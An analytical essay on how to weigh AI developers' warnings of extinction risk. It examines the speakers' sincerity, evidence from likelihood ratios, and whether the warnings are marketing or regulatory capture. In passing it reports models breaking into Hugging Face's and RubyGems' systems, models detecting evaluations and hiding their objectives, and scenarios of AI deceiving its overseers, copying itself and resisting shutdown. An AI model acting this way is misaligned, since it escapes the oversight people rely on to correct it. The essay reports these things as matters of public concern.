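# How to weigh AI developers' warnings that AI could cause mass death this decade

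## What AI developers have said, and what taking it at face value would mean

Since at least 2023, some developers of advanced AI have publicly warned that it could cause human extinction. Many work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some signed statements or gave interviews; others resigned, or posted on social media while still employed. They differ widely in what they expect to happen and by when. The warning that reached the largest audience dates from 8 September 2026.

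On that day Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Most of the coverage picked up a sentence from the third of his seven posts, which said that "the people building AI" "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press, but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of more than 150 million views within two days.

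Two serving Anthropic staff then backed him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems' goals and conduct match what people intend. He replied within an hour and a half, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a round-up of such posts. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

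The other was Samuel Marks, who leads a neighbouring safety team and wrote in a personal capacity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He thought it "could happen in the next few years", and said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

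### Three claims, often read as one

The same Axios report opened with the claim that the three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon gave that timeframe. Marks's "next few years" is close but vaguer. Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036, so more than half of them fall after this decade, whether it ends with 2029 or 2030. Working out his odds for this decade alone requires an assumption about how the risk is spread across the ten years, which he did not provide.

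The statements also differ in strength. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, so a person who puts the chance at 1% and a person who puts it at 60% can both sincerely say that AI could kill everyone. Of the three statements, only Hubinger's gives a minimum probability, 10%, but his wording leaves unclear whether that figure assumes that the laboratories carry on as they are or already allows for governments stepping in.

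Coxon and Marks were mainly describing what other people think. Such a claim can be accurate even if AI turns out to be harmless, and other insiders could check it against their own experience. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", as Zeteo recorded, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that "many researchers" held it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also alarmed, but did not know what probability he put on "literal extinction". Coxon himself wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so "the people building AI" cannot mean all of them. In the commentary *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher outside the big laboratories, guessed that a substantial group held the fear but was unsure whether it was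 a majority.

The developers' warnings differ in the loss they describe. Hubinger wrote "all humans", while Marks wrote of extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found that bracket grimly funny, since it is hard to name an outcome that is similarly bad. The vagueness also prevents a risk calculation. Risk analysts multiply the chance of a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable the exposed thing is, which they can't do while the loss is undefined. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave a conditional warning of mass death rather than extinction. He expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will lose control of it for good, and in that case "most people could die", as quoted in Axios' *AI's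 extinction debate breaks containment*.

A consistent forecaster must give a broad outcome at least as high a probability as any narrower outcome it includes. Somebody who gives 10% to extinction must therefore give at least 10% to mass death, and at least as much again to things going terribly wrong, but somebody who gives 10% to mass death could give less to extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That sounds more alarming than Hubinger's figure but may well be less so, because many disasters short of extinction would count. People in the field call all these numbers p(doom), meaning a person's own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some speakers use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse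 of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

The speakers do agree that the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet. Gaydio, a British radio station, quotes Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but, as the title indicates, considered the alignment of later systems unsolved. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

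A reader therefore cannot refute the warning by pointing to a harmless chatbot, or prove it by pointing to this year's accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Coxon called the episode a warning shot, and Marks pointed to break-ins of this kind in his own thread. They are evidence that developers cannot fully contain the models they have now. Most of the disagreement is about how far that evidence applies to a system much more capable than any of its makers.

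Besides making forecasts, some AI developers have described the current state of their own field. Hubinger wrote "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Marks described the available techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Wang wrote that no viable scientific plan existed. A head of alignment science is about as well placed as anyone to know whether there is a plan for aligning superintelligence, and outsiders can ask to see it. These reports can be well founded even if an estimate of the probability of extinction by 2036 is a guess.

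### How the deaths would come about

Hubinger, as GDN Online noted, did not spell out how AI would kill people, but the field has two main answers.

The first is loss of control. In this scenario, companies hand more and more of their AI research to AI systems, and each generation helps build a more capable successor. The cycle speeds up until people can no longer follow what the systems are doing or check what they are aiming at. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long argued for extreme caution. It argues that nothing prevents AI from surpassing human abilities, that very capable systems will probably pursue goals, and that present methods will probably give them the wrong ones. It concludes that a system that pursued the wrong goals and surpassed humans economically, scientifically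 and militarily would be lethal, since it could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being switched off.

An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that people might not notice in time that a model is misaligned. Models are becoming good at telling when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in tests reveals less and less about how they behave elsewhere, and they "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

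The second answer is misuse, in which the AI obeys a user who wants to do harm, for example by making a biological or chemical weapon or crippling a country's essential infrastructure. This requires only a person willing to try and a model that reduces the skill needed for such an attack, not superintelligence or an AI with goals of its own. Misuse is more likely to cause mass death than extinction. The September posts were mainly about the first route, but p(doom) figures often cover both, which is another reason two people with the same number may have very different views of the danger.

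### An older claim than it looked

Much of the public first encountered these ideas in September 2026, but people at the AI laboratories had known about them for years. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger and colleagues note that the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The statement gives no probability or date, which probably made more people willing to sign it.

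Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google that same month to speak freely. His usual figure for AI-driven extinction is 10% to 20%, but he has given others. He once suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, a milder claim than Hubinger's headline figure of 10% over half that time. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He told CNN, in remarks that Axios reported, that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Amodei gave his 25% in 2025. Surveys of machine-learning researchers had found comparable worries earlier still.

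Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products"; the post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about one million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

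To explain why Coxon's post travelled so much further, Lichtenberg points to existing public anger about data centres and to an availability cascade. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 150 million views are no reason to trust him more or less than Sharma.

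Still, by September Christiano had written that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, and Gaydio quotes Hubinger as saying that self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought". Those shifts, and the seniority of the people who reported them, were what was new to someone who already knew the older statements.

### Three questions inside "face value"

Taken literally, Hubinger's one-in-ten chance that everyone dies equals, in expected deaths, the certain loss of over 800 million of the more than eight billion people alive. Axios compared the warning to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not yet know how to make it safe.

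Taking the warnings "at face value" could mean accepting any of three claims. The first is that the speakers believe what they say. The second is that their beliefs on this subject are reliable. The third is that a particular course of action follows, such as a treaty, a ban, a slower pace of development or a change of career. Most of the argument in September was about the speakers' sincerity. Critics called the posts hype ahead of Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, and defenders answered that the fear was real. Both sides often wrote as if winning that point would settle the other two.

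People often hold sincere but mistaken beliefs about the future, even about technologies they know well, so a developer's sincerity does not show that a warning is right. Lambert, for example, thinks Coxon is "acting genuinely and with good intentions" and that plenty of laboratory staff share Coxon's views, but he largely disagrees with those views. He thinks many of these staff are out of touch and that life inside a company where everyone talks this way distorts judgement. He also thinks they overrate what recursive self-improvement can deliver, because people and organisations will remain bottlenecks. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but regards AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks as well worth discussing.

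A company could also exaggerate its fears to impress investors and happen to be right about the danger. Proof that the company was insincere would remove one reason to believe the warning, without changing how dangerous AI is.

Even if the speakers are both sincere and right, what to do remains an open question. Coxon resigned and wrote that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Hubinger, who has the same fear and has put a number on it, stayed at Anthropic. The company told City AM that it favours a lawful and verifiable arrangement for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. They could agree exactly on the odds of mass death and still disagree about how to lower them, because that depends on what rivals and other governments would do next. Fortune (2026) fairly complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled,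 anxious, and unsure what to do next".

One can answer the third question while leaving the first two open. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wrote to the prime minister and the head of the United Nations that the talk ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", and concluded: "Either way, governments must now step in." This may be hasty, but it is coherent, because a modest chance of a very large loss can justify precautions that nobody would take against a small loss.

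### How much a warning should move anyone

The first two questions are about evidence. A standard measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose that one in ten of the cars that come into a garage has worn brakes. The mechanic is careful: she tells 90% of the owners with worn brakes to replace them, and by mistake tells 10% of the other owners the same. Her advice is then nine times as probable when the brakes are worn as when they are sound, so the likelihood ratio is 9. To use it, write the starting probability as odds and multiply:

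new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 9, or even odds, so an owner who hears "replace them" should move from 10% to 50%. Counting cars gives the same answer. Out of a hundred cars, the mechanic flags nine of the ten with worn brakes and nine of the ninety with sound ones, so half of her warnings are right.

A garage that makes its money selling brake pads might tell 90% of its customers to buy some, whatever the state of their brakes. The ratio is then 1, and the car's owner should stay at 10%. A third mechanic is honest. He worries about brakes and replaced his own last week, but he can't tell a worn pad from a sound one, so he also tells nine in ten customers to replace theirs. His ratio is also 1. A customer could be certain he was sincere and still learn nothing from his advice about whether the brakes were worn.

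A post like Hubinger's bears on two hypotheses. The first is that he believes AI may well kill everyone. How strongly the post supports that depends on how often people who did not believe it would write such a thing anyway, for money or attention. The second is that AI really is that dangerous. How strongly the post supports that depends on how much more likely a safety researcher at Anthropic would be to feel this frightened if the danger were real than if it were not. If the company mostly attracts people who were already worried, we would expect to find frightened staff there either way, so the post could be very strong evidence of his belief but weak evidence of the danger. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which is evidence that he is sincere but does not make the danger more likely.

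## Testing the suspicion that the warnings are marketing

Coxon's unvested shares did little to calm the sceptics, because most of them suspected the companies rather than him. A company that says its product might end the world also tells people it is extraordinarily powerful, and in September Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling shares to the public. Critics on the left had argued for years that such warnings promote the product, and by 2024 the Republican politicians JD Vance and Ted Cruz were making versions of the same argument.

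The suspicion comes in three versions. The first is that fear advertises the technology by making it sound powerful and the company's shares worth buying. The second is that fear leads to rules that big companies can handle but small ones can't. The third is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. An executive could do any of these things and still believe every word of the warning, since people often profit from what they believe. The useful evidence is therefore evidence that would look different if the fear were fake.

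### Fear as advertising

Executives who made up the fear to sell AI would have had no reason to voice it before there was anything to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voiced it in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he was running the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He opened a post on his personal blog by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said publicly that AI would probably destroy the world, though he expected some "great companies" to come first.

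Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show what Altman was saying privately in the same months. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This email is weaker evidence than the blog post. Musk was already known for his alarm about AI and had money to give, so Altman had a motive to sound alarmed to him, whatever he really thought.

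Amodei's interest in AI's risks also predates his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he dates his work on them to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, and links to a paper he co-wrote that year. The paper was about accidents, and its running example was a cleaning robot. It shows that he cared about safety early on, but not that he feared extinction at the time.

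The people who have made the most money from AI mostly play down its dangers, though they would have reason to spread fear if fear sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, told an interviewer he had never worried about the technology, and Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

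However, these firms already had other profitable products. A young lab that has to raise billions by promising to change everything may find fear more useful than Microsoft does. So these firms' silence counts against the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear to sell AI, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

Someone faking fear for an audience would also be calmer in private. Coxon reported the reverse, and he repeated on the BBC that laboratory staff are privately frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). If he is right about executives too, his account nearly refutes the crudest version of the suspicion. But he did not name them, and nobody outside those conversations can check what they said. Amodei's reaction, however, was public. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with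 him," he said, as quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). A company that wanted only to protect its share sale might have disputed Jacob's claims instead.

### Why executives went quiet, and then got loud

In an online discussion, an employee of a frontier laboratory gave a sceptic two further arguments. First, the companies most willing to take costly precautions also talk most about catastrophe, while Meta, which nobody regards as unusually scrupulous, hardly mentioned it. Hype would not produce that pattern. Second, executives typically discuss extinction when their company is a small research outfit and go quiet as commercial pressure grows, leaving junior staff to do most of the talking. It would be strange for executives to go quiet at that stage if the warnings were meant to attract investors.

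Altman's record up to 2024 fits the second argument well. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence didn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei's public statements shifted in the same direction, but less. He published 14,000 words on AI's benefits in October 2024, and a year later, while the Trump administration was criticising his company, he wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025).

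Amodei called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026, with a share sale approaching, when an executive following the old pattern would have kept quiet. Four days after Coxon's post, he wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

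The change has at least three possible explanations. The danger may have become more obvious, as Amodei says. Fear may have become profitable. Or executives may have been trying to keep frightened staff. The laboratory employee had conceded this last motive, thinking that an insincere executive would be performing for employees rather than investors.

The dates are some evidence against either the share sale or Coxon being the main cause. Amodei had already published a 20,000-word warning in January (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), and in July he signed a staff letter about the pace of AI. Altman, by contrast, responded to the same alarm in September by saying OpenAI would not go public this year "given everything happening with safety". This is evidence against the theory that fear helps sell shares, unless he had another reason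 for the delay, such as OpenAI's finances.

The warnings also went down badly with people who have power over the companies, so if they were a publicity campaign, it was one that harmed the companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found lawmakers and White House advisers in both parties who wished the industry's leaders would stop talking. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". By late October the Federal Trade Commission was preparing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

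Investors may have welcomed Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85. They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei couldn't have known in advance how the market would react, but nobody can now assume that safety announcements hurt Anthropic's share price.

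So the argument that executives warn despite their commercial interests is somewhat weaker than it was. Altman's 2015 writing is better evidence of what he believed than anything either chief executive said this autumn.

None of these tests rules out a subtler version of the advertising charge. Anthropic may not need to persuade anyone that AI is terrifying, because it sells itself as the careful company in a dangerous trade. Amodei openly describes this strategy as a "race to the top", in which good practice attracts customers and recruits until rivals have to copy it. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. The company wrote in its draft prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press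 report on the final version, described the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point".

This part of the suspicion is true, but it reveals little about whether the warnings are sincere. A maker of smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire and may still be right to fear it. The brand does give Anthropic a reason to settle on a level of alarm high enough to make care valuable and low enough that a careful company can go on building. Amodei's published view is at about that level. He says of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", and has elsewhere criticised "doomerism". That may be his honest estimate, but it is also convenient for his company.

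### What the prospectus says, and why it says it

On 26 October, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. In a widely quoted sentence from the section on risks, the company wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the sentence in full. By the Associated Press's count, the risk section took up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had devoted 38 pages to risks.

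As a confession, this is weaker than it first appears, even though it risked putting off the people it was addressed to, whose money Anthropic wanted.

American law requires a company selling shares to disclose the important risks. If it leaves out a material risk and the shares then fall, buyers can sue, and under the Securities Act of 1933 they generally don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But buyers lose nothing when a company warns of a disaster that never happens, so they have little to sue over. A prudent lawyer therefore includes the risk. By October, leaving out concerns "within our organization" would have been reckless, because Hubinger had already published his own estimate of the risk.

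Anthropic also chose its wording carefully. It reported that people had raised concerns but didn't say it shared them. The danger it described depended on developers failing to use "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows that printing such a sentence is only weak evidence that Anthropic's executives believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of companies in Anthropic's position would print it if their executives believed it, and 85% would print it if they didn't. The ratio is 95 divided by 85, or about 1.1, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the executives were sincere should raise that to about 53%.

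Legal caution doesn't fully explain Anthropic's warning. Reuters found few if any companies that had ever warned investors their technology might cause human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). But Anthropic's 93 pages are a poor measure of how much it fears AI, because they also cover its dependence on a few large customers, local opposition to data centres and a dispute with the Pentagon.

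The duller passages are more informative, because they describe things that have already happened or that limit the company now. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have already bypassed its safeguards. Its models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that some models have become better at evading safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure their alignment. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. These statements bear more on whether the danger is real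 than on whether anyone at Anthropic is afraid, and an outside evaluator with enough access could check several of them.

### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often at the expense of smaller competitors. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has pressed this charge harder than almost anyone. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He objected to the requests Amodei had attached. He told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former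 AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The suspicion isn't confined to the right. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, also described the companies' plans for joint self-regulation as "cartelization", and suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were burning through investors' money. This theory is cleverer than the usual one because it explains why even an executive with no fear of AI might welcome a binding limit on everyone. Laboratories spend enormous sums because their rivals do, so if all of them had to slow down together, each could spend less without falling behind.

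An executive who sincerely feared AI would also want a limit on all companies, because slowing down alone means losing ground to rivals who don't. We therefore can't tell from the request for a collective limit whether the warning is sincere. The details of the proposed rules are better evidence, because a company seeking protection would want rules that shield it from lawsuits, override stricter state laws and fall hardest on smaller rivals.

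In his November proposals, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This is nearly the opposite of what Sacks accused him of wanting.

Anthropic's record on state laws is messier. The November essay said a federal law should mostly set a floor, with states free to go further. Weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had proposed a draft bill that included federal preemption, which would let federal law override state AI laws. A senior policy official at the company then walked back parts of the bill. Anthropic explained that it opposes preemption unless rigorous federal rules are in place. That position is coherent, but Curi found that the episode had deepened distrust in Washington. The Center for AI Safety also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety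 bills.

Some of Amodei's proposals would burden small companies more than large ones, because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost much the same whatever a firm's revenue. Others would restrict the leading developers most. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one, which would slow the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. That would be an odd request from a market leader that cared only about its market position.

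Sacks is right on the facts about antitrust. Amodei did write that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Whether such coordination amounts to a cartel depends on what the companies would coordinate. An agreement on safety tests differs from an agreement on how many models to sell, but a general limit on the pace of progress would have some of the effects of both.

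The charge of regulatory capture looks stronger against other companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set binding safety rules for large models. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, thinks OpenAI's current proposals are vague and that the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied that it has engaged with both parties, the administration and state governments. But the theory that these firms spread fear to get regulation doesn't easily explain why they would oppose it. They may want weak federal rules mainly to prevent strong state rules.

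Someone can fully accept that the warnings are marketing and still think AI is dangerous. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), a column in *The New Republic*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, then urges readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Evidence of regulatory capture is a good reason to scrutinize who drafts a bill, but it doesn't show that a bill is unnecessary.

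### Attention for present harms

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has called Anthropic's safety reputation a "veneer" that the company used to market itself. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy, at the expense of addressing harm from technology people already use. Some of that harm comes from ordinary chatbot errors and some from misuse, such as the use of Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to create malware and steal Mexican government data.

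If warnings about extinction distracted people from current failures, companies would talk about distant danger while staying vague about those failures, and the press and politicians would follow their lead. Some evidence supports the first part of this prediction. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

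The evidence does not fit the second half of the suspicion well. Wimbish and Dayen noted that within days of Coxon's post, newspapers were reporting that Anthropic had halted research by several scientists that could have led to biological weapons, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked a software service called RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Reporters had become more curious about present-day accidents, and these accidents had become part of the case for slowing down. In its report on the existential risks in the prospectus, ABC gave a much smaller example, a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to Philadelphia police during a murder investigation.

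The warnings might still distract people more slowly, by affecting which problems get laws and research money. Wimbish and Dayen worry about this. They think panic is a terrible setting for making policy, and ask why Congress doesn't just use existing laws. Their worry about priorities is reasonable, but the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone is sincere. A company could be honestly preoccupied with extinction and neglect chatbot errors as a result. Khlaaf's complaint would then be correct, but the preoccupation wouldn't be evidence that the fear was fake.

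### What the companies have given up

Words are mostly what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when they are false as when they are true. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would lose too much by doing it. To test a company's warnings of catastrophe, readers can therefore ask what the company has given up.

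Anthropic has given up some time. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

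The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the benefit much lower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group uses its model to estimate that delaying the run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because only the pretraining run stops. Anthropic's researchers continue their other work, so the run should benefit from six more weeks of it when it starts. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company keeps it up, because it recurs with every new model. The group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and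 a half to five months.

Those estimates measure how much safer the delay makes the world. The test of Anthropic's sincerity is how much it gave up, which need not match the safety benefit. Six weeks without a new flagship model could lose it customers even if humanity gains only a few days. Anthropic also announced the delay after selling its shares, too late to raise the price it got for them. The delay is therefore real but modest evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings. A company that thought the danger was nonsense could still have afforded the delay, and might have considered the good publicity worth the loss.

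OpenAI has made similar kinds of sacrifices. Altman put off the share sale, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the company had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. Shelving a model that fails its tests is some evidence of caution, but any firm worried about lawsuits might do the same.

Anthropic's most expensive stand was over how the US government could use its models. In February it refused terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Its executives are evidently capable of losing business over a principle, which makes it harder to believe that everything they do is marketing. But the dispute wasn't about extinction, so it doesn't show that they fear it.

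However, Anthropic also kept developing new models. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay. In a sample week in July, it used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

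The sharpest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three specific charges by the center, including the lobbying mentioned above and the charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.

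The remaining charge deserves the most weight. In February 2026, according to the center, Anthropic removed the unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for when more capable models require stronger safeguards. Such a commitment demands little of a company until the day it applies, and then it demands a great deal. A company that had meant the promise partly as branding might be expected to drop it as that day seemed to get closer, but so might a company that had come to think pausing was useless unless others did too, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. When Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic's spokesperson still pointed to this policy in the company's defence, City AM reported.

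Many of the statement's signatories are not sceptics about the danger. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the ultra-cautious Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People who agree on so little about AI can agree that Anthropic trades on its reputation for safety, because that charge is compatible with almost any view of how dangerous AI is. Soares, for example, can believe both that the danger is real and that Anthropic is making it worse.

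### Companies, executives and staff

The suspicion is largely right about companies. Anthropic uses its reputation for caution to win customers, staff and political influence, and its chief executive has explained how. A warning in a press release or a prospectus has passed through people whose job is to protect the business, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believes. A company's actions when caution would hurt its business are better evidence, and so far that record is mixed.

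Executives are harder to judge. Altman's 2015 statement makes it likely that he was afraid at the time, but he has since told different audiences such different things that his present view is unclear. Amodei has been more consistent, and he probably means what he says about the danger. His confidence that Anthropic's approach can make the danger very small deserves more suspicion, because the company's business depends on that part of his view.

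The marketing theory has little basis when the warnings come from ordinary staff. The best evidence of how many of them are worried is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from July 2026. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, more than *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day the letter came out, probably because people went on signing. The signatories work for companies that compete fiercely with one another, including Meta, whose chief AI scientist signed. This weakens both the old argument that the least cautious firms say the least and the idea that fear is one company's sales technique.

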